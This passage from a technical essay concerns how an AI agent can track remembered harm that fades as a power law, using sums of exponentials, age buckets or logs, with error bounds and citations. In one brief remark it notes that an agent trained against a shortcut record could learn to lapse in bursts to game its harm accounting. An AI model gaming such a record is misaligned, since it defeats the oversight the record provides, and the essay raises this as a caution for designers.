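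An agent can carry only a finite sample of these rates. A logarithmic scale for s, where every tenfold change covers the same distance, helps in choosing them. When α = 1, each short stretch of that scale contributes to the remaining harm in proportion to sx·e^(−sx). This curve peaks at s = 1/x and drops to a tenth of its height where s is 26 times smaller or five times larger. At x = 100, nearly all of the remaining harm comes from time constants between 20 and 2,600 steps. At a greater age the curve moves along the scale but keeps its shape, so rates spaced evenly on the scale sample it equally well at every age.

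If neighbouring rates differ by a factor of e^h, the sampled version of the curve is

1/x ≈ h Σ e^(kh) exp(−e^(kh) x),

summed over all whole numbers k. *On the expansion of solutions of Laplace-like equations* (2018) gives its relative error as about 4π h^(−1/2) e^(−π²/h). The sum ripples above and below the true curve by that fraction, and the ripple repeats each time x grows by a factor of e^h. The table applies the formula to several spacings. A decade is a tenfold range of x.

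| Ratio between neighbouring rates | Exponentials per decade | Largest relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.001% |

Slightly more than tripling the number of exponentials per decade cuts the error by a factor of about 10,000. These figures exclude the two ends of the range, where a finite sum has no neighbouring terms on one side.

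### Updating several totals at once

A finite sum has the form

k(u) ≈ w_1 λ_1^u + w_2 λ_2^u + … + w_m λ_m^u,

where λ_i = e^(−1/τ_i) and τ_i is the time constant of the ith exponential. The agent keeps m totals and updates each one as it would under plain exponential fading, so that

F_i,t = λ_i F_i,t−1 + x_t and H_t ≈ w_1 F_1,t + … + w_m F_m,t.

The agent adds each harm to every total. The harm fades sooner from the fast totals than from the slow ones, and the agent applies the weights only when it adds the totals up. With these m totals in the state, the Bellman equation holds exactly for the approximate curve. Any remaining error comes from the difference between that curve and the power law.

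Bochud and Challet (2008), in *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials*, give a simple recipe for the weights and time constants. They wanted it for averaging the volatility of financial markets. They match each exponential to the height and slope of x^(−α) at one point, x = β^i, where β is a fixed ratio. This gives the exponential a time constant of β^i/α and a weight of (e/β^i)^α. The other exponentials also add to the sum at that point, so the total is too large. In the simplest version of the recipe, they shrink all the weights by the same factor, chosen so that the sum is exactly right at x = 1.

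With α = 1, β = 10 and four exponentials, the time constants are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The weights are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, each divided by

e^(−1) + 0.1e^(−0.1) + 0.01e^(−0.01) + 0.001e^(−0.001) = 0.4693.

In terms of the age u, the recovery curve becomes

k(u) ≈ 0.784e^(−u) + 0.193e^(−u/10) + 0.021e^(−u/100) + 0.002e^(−u/1000).

About 78% of a lapse fades with a time constant of one step, and only 0.2% with a time constant of 1,000 steps. That 0.2% accounts for nearly all of what the agent remembers after 1,000 steps.

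### How good are four exponentials?

The table compares this fit with the true curve, and also with a corrected version that Bochud and Challet propose.

| x = 1 + u | True value, 1/x | Four exponentials | With corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0999 | 0.1001 |
| 42 | 0.0238 | 0.0192 | 0.0193 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00978 | 0.01001 |
| 470 | 0.00213 | 0.00153 | 0.00189 |
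| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00078 | 0.00100 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.000014 | 0.000018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |

The uncorrected fit is nearly exact at x = 10, 2% too low at 100 and 22% too low at 1,000. Between these points it is too low by up to about 19% when x is under 100, and by up to 28% when x is between 100 and 1,000. Beyond 1,000 it falls much too fast, because the slowest exponential has a time constant of 1,000. At x = 5,000 it gives 7% of the true value.

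The shortfall in the last decade has the same cause. At x = 10, about a fifth of the total comes from the two exponentials slower than the one matched to that point, but at x = 1,000 there are no slower ones to contribute. Bochud and Challet correct for this by setting the weights in order, starting from the slowest exponential. The slowest keeps its full weight, and each faster one gets only enough to fill the gap left by the slower ones. In this example the slowest weight rises by 28% and the others change by less than 4%. The corrected fit is within about 0.1% at 10, 100 and 1,000, and the worst shortfall between 100 and 1,000 drops from 28% to 12%. The correction does not remove the sag of 18 or 19% in the earlier decades, which comes from using only one exponential per decade.

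For α = 2, Bochud and Challet found that the uncorrected recipe works best with about 1.7 exponentials per decade, a ratio of about 3.9 between neighbours. For α = 1.15, an exponent they connect with market volatility, five exponentials best cover three decades, which is almost the same density. Adding more exponentials increases the error because of how the recipe sets the weights. It fixes the sum at x = 1 but leaves out exponentials faster than the first, which would also contribute there. With dense spacing, the missing contribution is large, so all the weights come out too big. Starting the series with a few faster exponentials avoids the problem.

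The error in remembered harm can be smaller than the worst error in the curve. If the assistant lapses at each of 1,000 steps, the true total is 7.49 and the uncorrected fit gives 6.73, which is 10% too low. But the fit can never exceed 7.52, while the true total reaches 14.4 after a million steps. The total from a sum of fading exponentials always levels off, so a designer has to choose a horizon before choosing the exponentials.

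### Covering more decades

Extending the horizon takes few extra exponentials. With a ratio of about 4.1 between neighbouring rates, 37 exponentials approximate 1/x to within 1% over eighteen orders of magnitude, according to *On the expansion of solutions of Laplace-like equations*. If a step lasts one second, that range covers more than twice the age of the universe. The same spacing needs 12 exponentials for a thousand steps, 17 for a million and 22 for a billion. Each decade adds about 1.6 exponentials, and about seven more are needed to cover the two ends of the range.

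Physicists have long used such sums to simulate particles in crowded fluids, where the drag on a particle depends on its past motion. In *Finite-range viscoelastic subdiffusion in disordered systems with inclusion of inertial effects*, Goychuk and Pöschel (2020) approximated a memory that fades as t^(−0.6). With a ratio of 5, their 11 exponentials were accurate to about 1% over three decades and to 5% over five. Increasing the number to 18 kept the error below 1% over eight decades. They also report that 60 exponentials with a ratio of 2 would be accurate to better than 0.001% over more than eight decades.

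Bochud and Challet contrast this with a memory built from a standard model of polymer chains, in which the exponentials all have equal weight and their rates grow as a power of their position in the list. That spacing needs about 100 exponentials for an acceptable fit over two decades. They also mention a study of proteins that used 600 exponentials for two decades, although only a few contributed significantly.

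*Markovian embedding of fractional superdiffusion* (Siegle, Goychuk and Hänggi, 2010) gives a rule of thumb that N exponentials cover about N log_10(b) − 2 decades if neighbouring rates differ by a factor b. The paper uses 13 exponentials with b = 5, which cover about seven decades. The two subtracted decades are roughly the width of the hump described above, which has to fit inside the range of rates at every age.

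The rule assumes an accuracy of a few per cent, and higher accuracy requires more exponentials at the slow end. By this rule, 60 exponentials with a ratio of 2 should cover sixteen decades, but at 0.001% accuracy they cover little more than eight. If the sum leaves out all rates slower than s, the curve at age t loses a fraction of order (st)^α. For α = 0.6, keeping that fraction below 0.001% requires time constants up to about 200 million times the longest age, and these take up eight decades of rates.

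This could matter for resentment, because the forgiveness data gave an exponent of about 0.45 on the odds scale. An accuracy of 1% would then require time constants up to about 28,000 times the horizon, compared with 100 times for 1/(1+u). But exponentials that slow hardly change within the horizon, so a few can replace many. *Exponential sum approximations for $t^{-\beta}$* (2016) therefore spaces the slow rates further and further apart, then merges many of the remaining slow terms using Prony's method, a classical technique for fitting exponentials.

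### Why the number grows with two logarithms

The error formula gives a general rule. Apart from the factor in front, the ripple has size e^(−π²/h), so an error of ε requires a logarithmic spacing of about h = π²/ln(1/ε). The rates have to cover the ages from one step to the horizon T, a distance of ln T on the logarithmic scale. Dividing the distance by the spacing gives

m ≈ ln(T) · ln(1/ε) / π²,

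plus the terms at the ends. State size therefore grows roughly as log(horizon) times log(1/error). Squaring the horizon doubles this part of the count, and so does squaring the error, for example from 1% to 0.01%. The formula is a guide to growth and not to the actual number. For a thousand steps and 1% it gives about 3, while the construction above uses 12, because the factor in front of the ripple and the two ends are not negligible at that size.

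A better choice than evenly spaced rates might need fewer exponentials. *Approximation of 1/x by Exponential Sums in [1,∞)* (Braess and Hackbusch, 2004) studies the sum of m exponentials whose largest absolute error is smallest. On a finite range, this error shrinks like e^(−cm) for some constant c. On the infinite range from 1 upwards, the paper proves a bound of the form e^(−c√m). These results are for 1/x, and the same substitution x = 1 + u applies them to remembered harm.

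Braess and Hackbusch (2009), in *On the Efficient Computation of High-Dimensional Integrals*, explain where such bounds come from. They prove that for any mixture of exponentials with non-negative weights, and any 2n points, some sum of n exponentials matches the mixture exactly at those points. If P is a polynomial that is zero at those points, the error at x is at most twice the mixture's starting value times |P(x)/P(−x)|. The points must then be chosen to keep this ratio small over the whole range, which mathematicians have known how to do since Zolotarev's work in the nineteenth century.

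The same theorem implies that the fitted sum always lies below the true curve beyond the last point where the two match. An agent that uses this sum as its memory therefore underestimates the harm left by its oldest lapses, however many exponentials it uses.

*Approximation by short exponential sums with geometric error decay* (2026) quotes a bound of 8 exp(−π²m/ln(4T)) on the error of the best sum of m exponentials for 1/(1+u) up to age T. Solving for m gives the following numbers.

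| Largest absolute error | T = 1,000 | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| 0.000001 | 14 | 25 | 36 |

The rows and columns show the product of logarithms, but the errors here are fractions of the original harm, not of the harm that remains. At age 1,000, about 0.001 of the harm remains, so an allowed error of 0.01 would let the fit be too high by ten times the true value or drop to zero. That may be good enough for an assistant with a single old lapse, but small errors can add up over thousands of lapses, so a relative error is the safer target in that case.

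The difference between the two kinds of error also explains the square root on the infinite range. Beyond age 1/ε, the curve 1/(1+u) is smaller than ε, so the sum can fall to zero there without the error exceeding ε. The effective horizon T is therefore 1/ε, and the rule gives m ≈ ln²(1/ε)/π², or ε ≈ e^(−π√m). Braess and Hackbusch's numerical results suggest that the bounds for infinite ranges have the right form but could be sharper.

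### What the table of future harms implies

Kronecker's test gave the exact state size as the rank of a table with k(i+j) in row i and column j. For an approximation, the table's singular values are more useful, because they measure how close it is to a table of lower rank. The three-by-three corner of the table for 1/(1+u) has singular values of 1.408, 0.122 and 0.0027. Its rank is 3, but a table of rank 2 matches it to within 0.0027, about 0.2% of the largest singular value. Each of the tiny determinants found earlier is the product of a corner's singular values, which is 1/2160 for this corner.

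In *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure*, Beckermann and Townsend (2016) prove that the singular values of every such table fall quickly if the table is positive definite, as it is for all the power laws here. Such a table with n rows and columns is within a fraction ε of one whose rank is of order log(n) · log(1/ε). At an accuracy of 1%, their explicit upper bound on this rank is 22 for n = 500, the size of the table halfway through a run of 1,000 steps, and 42 for n = 500,000. The true ranks may be lower.

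The closest table of lower rank may not correspond to any memory the agent could use. In the table for a recovery curve, every entry depends only on i + j, and if the lower-rank table lacks this pattern, no fixed update rule produces it. Still, any linear memory with m variables produces a table of rank m or less, so its error, measured in the same way, is at least the (m+1)th singular value of the recovery curve's table.

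Beckermann and Townsend use rational functions to bound singular values, but mathematicians can also start from sums of exponentials that approximate 1/x. *On the singular values of matrices with high displacement rank* (2017) shows that, for a closely related class of matrices, the bounds from both methods shrink at the same geometric rate.

Beylkin and Monzón (2005), in *On approximation of functions by exponential sums*, turn the table into a practical method for computing a short sum that achieves a chosen accuracy. *On the Approximation of Singular Functions by Series of Non-integer Powers* (2023) describes the method as an analysis of the singular values of a table of function values, and criticizes it for guaranteeing accuracy only at equally spaced points. This limitation doesn't matter for an agent that acts in discrete steps, because the age of a harm is always a whole number of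 steps.

The best sum for 1/x in Braess and Hackbusch's sense is unique, but it is difficult to compute when m is large because, as Hackbusch explains, the error becomes too small to handle comfortably. At the accuracy an assistant's designer is likely to want, using evenly spaced rates and a few extra terms avoids this problem.

### The "curse of memory"

Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, arrive at far larger numbers. They study linear recurrent networks, which are linear memories under another name, with the number of variables m called the width. For curves that fade like t^(−(1+ω)), their estimate of the width needed for an error of ε is of order

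ω ε^(−1/ω).

As ω approaches zero, so that the memory becomes longer, this grows exponentially, hence the name. (They use the same name for the difficulty of learning long memories by training, which is a separate problem.)

The paper's theorem on approximation rates requires exponential fading, so the estimate sets the power law to zero after a time T and approximates what is left. The cutoff causes an error of order T^(−ω), and approximating the rest with a network of width m adds an error of order (ω/m)T^(1−ω). To reduce the first error to ε, T must be of order ε^(−1/ω). The second error then falls to ε only if m is of order ωε^(−1/ω).

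Li and colleagues measure error by the area between the two curves, while Braess and Hackbusch use the largest gap at any age. The area suits an agent that may do harm continually, because if the agent does at most one unit of harm per unit of time, the error in remembered harm cannot exceed the area.

Exponentials with evenly spaced logarithmic rates do much better even on this measure. Suppose their sum stays within a fraction δ of x^(−(1+ω)) from x = 1 to x = T. The whole area under the curve is 1/ω, so the errors up to T add at most δ/ω. After T, the sum lies somewhere between zero and a fraction δ above the curve, so the error is at most the area under the tail, T^(−ω)/ω. Allowing ε/2 for each part gives

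δ = ωε/2 and T = (2/(ωε))^(1/ω).

This horizon is as enormous as that of Li and colleagues, but the number of exponentials depends only on its logarithm. That number is of order (1/ω) ln²(2/(ωε)), which grows only slightly faster than 1/ω as ω shrinks. The table gives both counts for ε = 0.01. Li and colleagues' estimate omits a constant factor, so its column shows only orders of magnitude.

| ω | Horizon T | Estimate of Li and colleagues | Evenly spaced logarithmic rates |
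|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 160,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10^33 | 10^19 | 94 |

The two counts are consistent because the larger one is an upper bound from one particular construction. That construction treats the truncated curve like any other smooth function, without using the fact that a power law is a blend of exponentials. It therefore covers more curves, including irregular ones that follow a power law only at high ages, for which evenly spaced rates come with no guarantee. The rule of two logarithms also assumes a fixed horizon. Under the area measure, the horizon must grow as the allowed error shrinks, which turns log(1/ε) into its square.

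Li and colleagues say they have no matching lower bound and leave the question to future work. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) repeats that ε^(−1/ω) is not a lower bound on the best possible error. For pure power laws, the calculation above rules out any lower bound that grows exponentially as ω falls to zero. An irregular curve with the same tail might still need many more variables.

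Jiang and colleagues also describe conditions under which linear networks can approximate only targets that fade exponentially, which would exclude power laws. The networks must approximate the target and its derivatives uniformly as their width increases, and additional technical conditions must hold. These conditions matter because another theorem in the same line of work guarantees arbitrarily close approximations without requiring exponential fading. The sums used here need slower and slower rates as their accuracy improves, so they don't all fade at least as fast as any single exponential. The restriction therefore applies to networks whose slowest rate has a fixed limit, which a designer can avoid by setting the rates by hand.

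Over an unlimited horizon, no finite sum of fading exponentials can approximate 1/(1+u) or any slower curve with finite error under the area measure, because the area under the tail is infinite. If an assistant never stops lapsing, any such sum will eventually fail, as the four-exponential example did after about a thousand steps. The forgiveness studies' curve, with an exponent of 0.45, is one of these slower curves. A designer who wants a guarantee for such harms has to state how long the assistant will run or how often it can lapse.

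### Newer bounds, and what to fit

Recent work has extended the upper bounds more than it has lowered them. *On the Approximation of Stieltjes Functions by Exponential Sums and Rational Functions* (Braess and Hackbusch, 2024; journal version 2026) gives a single proof for a wide family of curves that includes x^(−α) for every α up to 1. It covers infinite ranges and relative error, and gives sharp error estimates for methods that use evenly spaced sampling points. Braess and Hackbusch also find that ratios of polynomials converge faster than exponential sums. This doesn't help an agent, because a ratio of polynomials in the age, such as the curve 1/(1+u) itself, generally has no finite update rule.

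The 2026 paper on short exponential sums has a similar limitation. It splits the range into consecutive intervals and uses a different sum for each, with the same relative error on every interval. An agent using this method would have to move each harm from one sum to the next at the right age, which requires the dates that the totals are supposed to replace. The agent needs a single sum that works at every age up to the horizon.

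A designer also has to decide which error to minimize, because the sum whose curve fits best may not give the most accurate results. Wiśniewski and Spiechowicz (2024), in *Dynamics of non-Markovian systems*, modelled a particle whose drag depends on its past motion through a memory that fades like (t+τ)^(−3), where τ is a short fixed time. They compared two sums of ten exponentials, each with a ratio of 10 between neighbouring time constants. The area between the approximate and true curves was 0.917 for the first sum and 4.505 for the second, and the first also had the smaller squared error. The second sum nevertheless reproduced the particle's motion more accurately. For a memory of harm, it would be sensible to compare candidate sums by their errors in remembered harm, or in the charge based on it, over simulated histories of lapses, rather than by curve fit alone.

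## Can other summaries of the past do better than a sum of exponentials?

A sum of exponentials discards the date of every lapse. A designer could instead keep a log of when each lapse happened and how much harm it did. The agent can then use the log to calculate remembered harm H exactly under any recovery curve, including one the designer adopts later.

The log grows with the number of lapses, and each new value of H takes one calculation per entry. An assistant that lapses once every hundred steps has 10,000 entries after a million steps. Recording which of the million steps a lapse occurred on takes 20 bits, so the whole log takes about 25 kilobytes, which any phone can store. The log is much harder to use as a state for planning, because every entry adds a variable.

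Deleting old entries would keep the log short. Under 0.5^u, this would barely change H, because a lapse more than 50 steps old counts for less than 10^−15. Under 1/(1+u), it could change H substantially. If the assistant lapses at every step for a million steps, keeping only the latest thousand lapses would lose about half of H.

### Keeping the latest dates and a formula for the rest

In ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, how easily a memory comes to mind depends on the same kind of sum, with t^(−0.5) added up over all the memory's past uses, where t is the time since each use. In 2006 Alexander Petrov proposed a shortcut that keeps the dates of the latest k uses and treats the older ones as evenly spread back to the first.

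The same idea works for 1/(1+u). Suppose there have been n equal lapses, the kth latest has age u_k and the oldest has age u_n. The n − k older lapses then contribute about

(n − k) · ln((1 + u_n)/(1 + u_k)) / (u_n − u_k).

With k = 3, the agent stores five numbers: the dates of the three latest lapses, the date of the first lapse and the number of lapses. The table applies the formula to three histories of 100 lapses. In all of them the latest three lapses have ages 0, 10 and 20, and the oldest has age 990, so the agent stores the same five numbers.

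| The other lapses | True H | Shortcut | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten steps | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1% too high |
| All just after the first | 1.24 | 1.52 | 23% too high |
| All just before the latest three | 2.84 | 1.52 | 46% too low |

The shortcut uses few resources and works well when lapses come at a steady rate. But an agent chooses when to risk a lapse, so one trained against this record could learn to lapse in bursts. The formula would then count some of those lapses as much older than they are.

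### Grouping lapses by age

A safer method groups lapses of similar age and stores one total for each group. The patent application *Computing Time-Decayed Aggregates Under Smooth Decay Functions* (Cormode, Korn and Tirthapura, 2013) sets boundaries at the ages where the weight has fallen by another constant factor. The method merges two neighbouring groups when both lie between the same two boundaries.

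With 1/(1+u) and a factor of 2, the boundaries divide ages into bands of 0, 1–2, 3–6, 7–14 and so on, each twice as wide as the one before. If the assistant lapses once at every step, the groups, or buckets, change as follows.

| Current step | Buckets, by the steps at which the lapses happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1; 2 |
| 3 | 1–2; 3 |
| 4 | 1–2; 3; 4 |
| 5 | 1–2; 3–4; 5 |
| 6 | 1–2; 3–4; 5; 6 |
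| 7 | 1–4; 5–6; 7 |

At step 3, the first two lapses have ages 2 and 1, which fall in the same band, so they merge. At step 7, the buckets for steps 1–2 and 3–4 both lie in the band for ages 3–6, so they merge too. By step 15 there are four buckets, which hold eight, four, two and one lapses. No more than two buckets are ever the same size, so 18 buckets are enough for the first thousand steps and 38 for the first million.

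To estimate H, the agent has to give each bucket a single weight. At step 7 the true total is 2.59. Using the weight of the oldest lapse in each bucket gives 2.24, and using the weight of the youngest gives 3. The true total must lie between these bounds, even if all the harm in a bucket happened at one step. The midpoint, 2.62, is about 1% too high. A cautious designer can count the upper bound against the agent.

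Merging works because, under a power law, lapses of different ages eventually count almost equally. Suppose two lapses are ten steps apart. Under 1/(1+u), the newer one counts 11 times as much as the older when the newer one is at age 0, 1.1 times as much at age 99, and 1.01 times as much at age 999. Under 0.5^u, the newer one always counts 1,024 times as much, so the two never become similar enough to merge.

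*Improved Algorithms for Time Decay Streams* (Braverman, Lang and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar scheme for clustering data points. It calculates in advance the age at which each run of 2, 4, 8 or more items can merge into one bucket. The number of buckets is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. After a million steps, that ratio is a million under 1/(1+u), which is about 20 doublings. Under 0.5^u it is a million doublings, or one bucket per step, so the paper uses a different method for exponential fading. An agent that needs only H can use a single running total when fading is exponential.

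High accuracy takes many more buckets than exponentials. To keep the error in H below 1% for every possible history, the weights in a bucket can differ by at most about 2%. Over a million steps, this requires about 550 age bands, each with one or two buckets, whereas 17 exponentials give the same accuracy. Reducing the error to 0.1% would take about 4,300 bands in total, but fewer than ten more exponentials. Slower fading reduces the number of bands needed, because the weights then differ less across a given range of ages. With the exponent of 0.45 from the forgiveness data, 1% accuracy takes about 270 bands, which is still many more than the number of exponentials.

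### The cost in bits

Counting variables can exaggerate the difference between curves, because one variable can hold many digits. Researchers who study data streams count bits instead. Cohen and Strauss began this work with upper and lower bounds on the number of bits needed for several families of curves, including power laws. In these results, N is the number of steps, and the summary may be off by a small fixed percentage.

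For exponential fading, the number of bits grows like log N, and it can't be smaller. Suppose fading follows 0.5^u and there has been a single lapse. Moving the lapse back one step halves H, so even a rough memory has to distinguish all N possible dates, which takes log_2 N bits. An ordinary running total comes close to this minimum, because it needs about log N bits to represent numbers as small as 0.5^N and a similar number of extra digits to keep rounding errors from building up.

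Under a power law, a simple set of buckets takes more memory. There are on the order of log N buckets, and an exact count in each can take log N bits, for a total of log² N. Rounding the counts reduces this. *Improved algorithms for polynomial-time decay and time-decay with additive error* (Kopelowitz and Porat, 2008) gives the first algorithm that needs only on the order of log N bits, which matches a lower bound.

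A fixed window, in which a lapse counts in full until it expires, needs more memory than exponential or power-law recovery. Datar and colleagues prove in *Stream statistics sliding window* that counting the events in a window of N steps to within a fraction ε takes on the order of (1/ε) log² N bits, and that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can improve on that order.

| Recovery curve | Variables for an exact linear memory | Growth in bits, with a small percentage error |
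|---|---|---|
| λ^u | 1 | log N |
| (1+u)^(−α) | no fixed number | log N |
| Fixed window of N steps | N | log² N |

For a million steps, log N is about 20 and log² N about 400, before constant factors that depend on the accuracy and the curve. By this measure, exponential and power-law memories grow at the same rate. The difference between one variable and infinitely many therefore comes largely from requiring a linear memory to be exact.

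That conclusion depends on measuring error as a percentage. A designer may not care whether an assistant distinguishes a harm of 10^−30 from one of 10^−40. If an error of 0.001 units is acceptable, a running total under 0.5^u needs only about 11 bits, however long the assistant runs. Under a power law, the memory still has to grow, because the harm from many old lapses can add up. If the assistant lapses at every step, the lapses in each tenfold range of ages contribute about 2.3 units, and the agent has to know which of these ranges contain lapses. Kopelowitz and Porat likewise find that allowing an absolute error saves space in some cases but not in others.

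### Questions that need more than the total

Cormode and colleagues' groups can also hold summaries that identify the most frequent items after weighting by age. Someone checking the assistant's record could use these to learn more than H, such as which kinds of lapse contribute most to the user's remaining annoyance. The method also accepts items that arrive out of order, such as a complaint on Friday about something the assistant did on Monday. A sum of exponentials can also include a late report if the agent first shrinks the harm by the right amount for each total.

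Some questions are harder to answer under exponential fading. *Time-decayed correlated aggregates over data streams* (Cormode, Tirthapura and Xu, 2009) studies sums over only those items that meet a condition chosen afterwards. For example, an auditor might ask how much remembered harm came from tasks above some level of importance, and choose the level only when asking. Under exponential fading or a fixed window, no efficient summary can guarantee a small percentage error on such questions, though a full log can answer any of them. The condition might exclude every recent lapse, and the guarantee would then have to hold for the tiny remainder of the old ones.

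A detailed record of when someone was upset is also sensitive. *Private Decayed Sum Estimation under Continual Observation* (2011) shows how to publish a running total with enough noise to hide individual events. For a power law, the method groups ages by weight and combines several private window counts. The published total has a percentage error of β plus an absolute error of order β^(−2), which stays bounded as the record gets longer. With β at 10%, the absolute error is of order 100, before constant factors. Even an assistant that lapses at each of a million steps has a remembered harm of only 14.4, so the method suits a total over thousands of users better than a record of one person's annoyance.

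### Letting the agent learn what to remember

When the recovery curve is unknown, a designer could train a recurrent network to predict the user's annoyance and let it learn its own summary of the past. The main difficulty is that old harms have little influence on training. Li and colleagues' "curse of memory" paper explains why for linear networks, which in the simplest case are sums of exponentials with adjustable weights and fading rates. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each parameter to reduce the error. For an exponential with rate w, an error in the learned curve at age t affects the change in w in proportion to t e^(−wt). With a time constant of ten steps (w = 0.1), an error at age 100 has about 1/800 of the influence of an equally large error at age 10.

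Training can therefore stall once the network has learned the recent past. Li and colleagues found that networks learned a sum of exponentials efficiently, but on a curve that keeps oscillating until a late age, the error plateaued for a long time before falling again. They saw similar plateaus with a nonlinear network and a more advanced training method on data from the Lorenz 96 system, a standard model of chaotic dynamics.

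Their theorem covers a curve made of a part the network already fits and a separate bump centred on a late age A. The time training spends on the plateau grows at least as fast as e^(cA)/A² for some positive constant c. For an assistant, such a bump could come from a mistake in a tax return that upsets the user only when an auditor finds it a year later. A power law has no quiet gap followed by a late bump, so the theorem doesn't show that learning 1/(1+u) takes exponentially long. If the designer sets the fading rates by hand and trains only the weights, fitting a known curve becomes an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly.

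The usual way of measuring errors during training also favours recent events. In *Improve Long-term Memory Learning Through Rescaling the Error Temporally*, Wang and Yan (2023) average the error over all times in training runs of length T. This gives age s a weight proportional to T − s, because an event can reach that age only during the last T − s steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, age 900 gets a tenth of the weight of age zero. Wang and Yan prove that any positive weighting of the times still favours recent events, and that only scoring the final output treats all ages equally.

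Wang and Yan tested this on a memory that fades as 1/t². For linear networks with 64 hidden units, scoring only the final output roughly halved the error in the learned curve, from 0.103 to 0.054. With the ordinary average, networks with 16 units did worse than networks with four (0.162 against 0.136). A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so the problem must have been in the training. They warn that scoring only the final output may make the results more variable when the data are noisy.

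### Why a learned long memory is fragile

*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Li, 2023) proves a related limit for nonlinear networks. Under some technical conditions, any memory that networks with bounded weights and common activation functions such as tanh can approximate stably must fade exponentially. Stable means that small changes to the parameters do not suddenly cause large errors, even as the networks grow. The paper measures memory by how fast the output is still changing a time t after a constant input begins.

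A single running total shows why. A time constant of 1,000 steps requires a surviving fraction of about 0.999 per step. If training changes this by 0.002, to 1.001, the harm grows instead of fading. After 10,000 steps, a unit of harm should have shrunk to about 0.00005, but the total is about 22,000. Approximating a power law more accurately requires slower exponentials, which leave less room for error.

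In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained tanh networks on a memory that fades as (t+1)^(−1.5). The networks needed 1,000 passes through the data to reach a good approximation, while about ten were typically enough for exponential memories. The larger the network, the smaller the parameter changes it could tolerate. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks to imitate randomly generated networks with 256 hidden units. They kept only the cases where the imitation was accurate and stable, and in all of these the imitated memory faded exponentially.

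The theorem doesn't rule out power-law memories if the designer changes how the network stores its rates. For example, the network can store a number θ and set the surviving fraction to exp(−e^θ), which is always between 0 and 1. A time constant of 1,000 steps corresponds to θ = −6.9, and changing θ by 0.01 changes the time constant by only about 1%. Wang and colleagues' linear networks approximated a power-law memory stably with rates stored in this kind of way.

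State-space models, which handle long sequences such as text, use similar protections. A basic state-space layer is a set of linear running totals with learned fading rates, and nonlinear steps connect the layers. A single layer with fixed rates is therefore a sum of exponentials, with the same limits as one built by hand. In Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, the input also affects how much of the state is kept. Such a model could learn to shrink several totals at once after an apology, which fixed rates cannot represent.

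Transformers, the networks behind most language models, work more like a log. Their attention mechanism stores an entry for every earlier token (a word or part of a word) and compares each new token with all of them. Log-linear attention, which Han Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more like age buckets because it groups earlier tokens into blocks and keeps a separate summary of each. The block sizes are powers of two, with the smallest blocks for the latest tokens, so the number of summaries grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The model learns each block's weight in training, so the error guarantee for ordinary buckets no longer applies.

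### What a planner can use

The table compares these records for harm that fades as 1/(1+u), over a run of a million steps.

| Record | Size | Error in H | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | one entry per lapse | none | every lapse and its date |
| Latest three dates and a formula | 5 numbers | no guarantee | recent lapses and the total number |
| Age buckets | several hundred or more | at most 1% | total harm in each range of ages |
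| Sum of exponentials | 17 totals | at most 1% | overlapping totals without dates |
| Trained recurrent network | the designer's choice | known only from tests | numbers with no assigned meaning |

A planner also has to predict how the record will change under each possible action. This is easiest for a sum of exponentials, because each total shrinks by its own fixed fraction and gains any new harm. With buckets, the planner also needs the current time, which determines which buckets merge next. Merging can also change the estimate of H when nothing has happened. In the seven-step example, merging the two oldest buckets raises the estimate from 2.59 to 2.62, which a planner would treat as new harm.

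A full log is more practical for planning than its size suggests, at least over a short period. If harms add and nothing reopens or repairs them, old lapses fade in the same way whatever the agent does next. The assistant with 10,000 logged lapses can therefore calculate their total harm at each of the next 100 steps once, before comparing plans. This takes a million simple calculations, which a computer finishes in well under a second. For each plan, the assistant then adds only the harm that plan would cause.

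This doesn't help with costs after the hundredth step, which still depend on the whole log. A trained policy or value function also usually needs a fixed number of inputs, so 17 totals suit it far better than a growing list. But a designer can keep both, using the totals as inputs for planning and storing the log on disk for audits. The log is also useful if the assistant runs for longer than planned and the sum needs a slower exponential. The assistant can use the log to calculate what the new total would be if it had been tracked from the start. Otherwise, the total would have to start at zero, as if the assistant had never done any harm.

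## How does an error in remembered harm change what the agent does?

An agent that plans with a few running totals uses a slightly wrong recovery curve. How much the error matters depends on how the charge uses remembered harm and on whether the agent can gain from the ages at which the curve is too low.

### From the curve to the charge

Let k be the true recovery curve, k̂ the fit, and Ĥ_t the remembered harm that the agent calculates from its totals. Both curves weight the same harm events, so

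H_t − Ĥ_t = Σ (k(u) − k̂(u)) x_(t−u).

If no step adds more than x_max units of harm, the error in H is at most x_max Σ |k(u) − k̂(u)|. A small gap that persists over many ages can therefore cause more error than a large gap at one age. The four-exponential fit to 1/(1+u) stays within 0.047 of the curve, but its gaps over 1,000 steps add up to 0.77. For an assistant that lapses at every step, the fit puts the total 0.76 too low, which is nearly the full 0.77.

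Suppose the charge changes by at most L per unit of H, and H affects only the charge, not what the user or anything else in the environment does. A given policy then produces the same harm events whichever curve the designer uses to calculate the charge. If the error in H is at most ε, the two charges differ by at most Lε at each step, and their discounted totals differ by at most Lε/(1−γ).

Write J(π) for the true discounted cost of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its cost under the fit. Let π* be the best policy under the true curve and π̂ the best under the fit. Then

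J(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + Lε/(1−γ) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + Lε/(1−γ) ≤ J(π*) + 2Lε/(1−γ).

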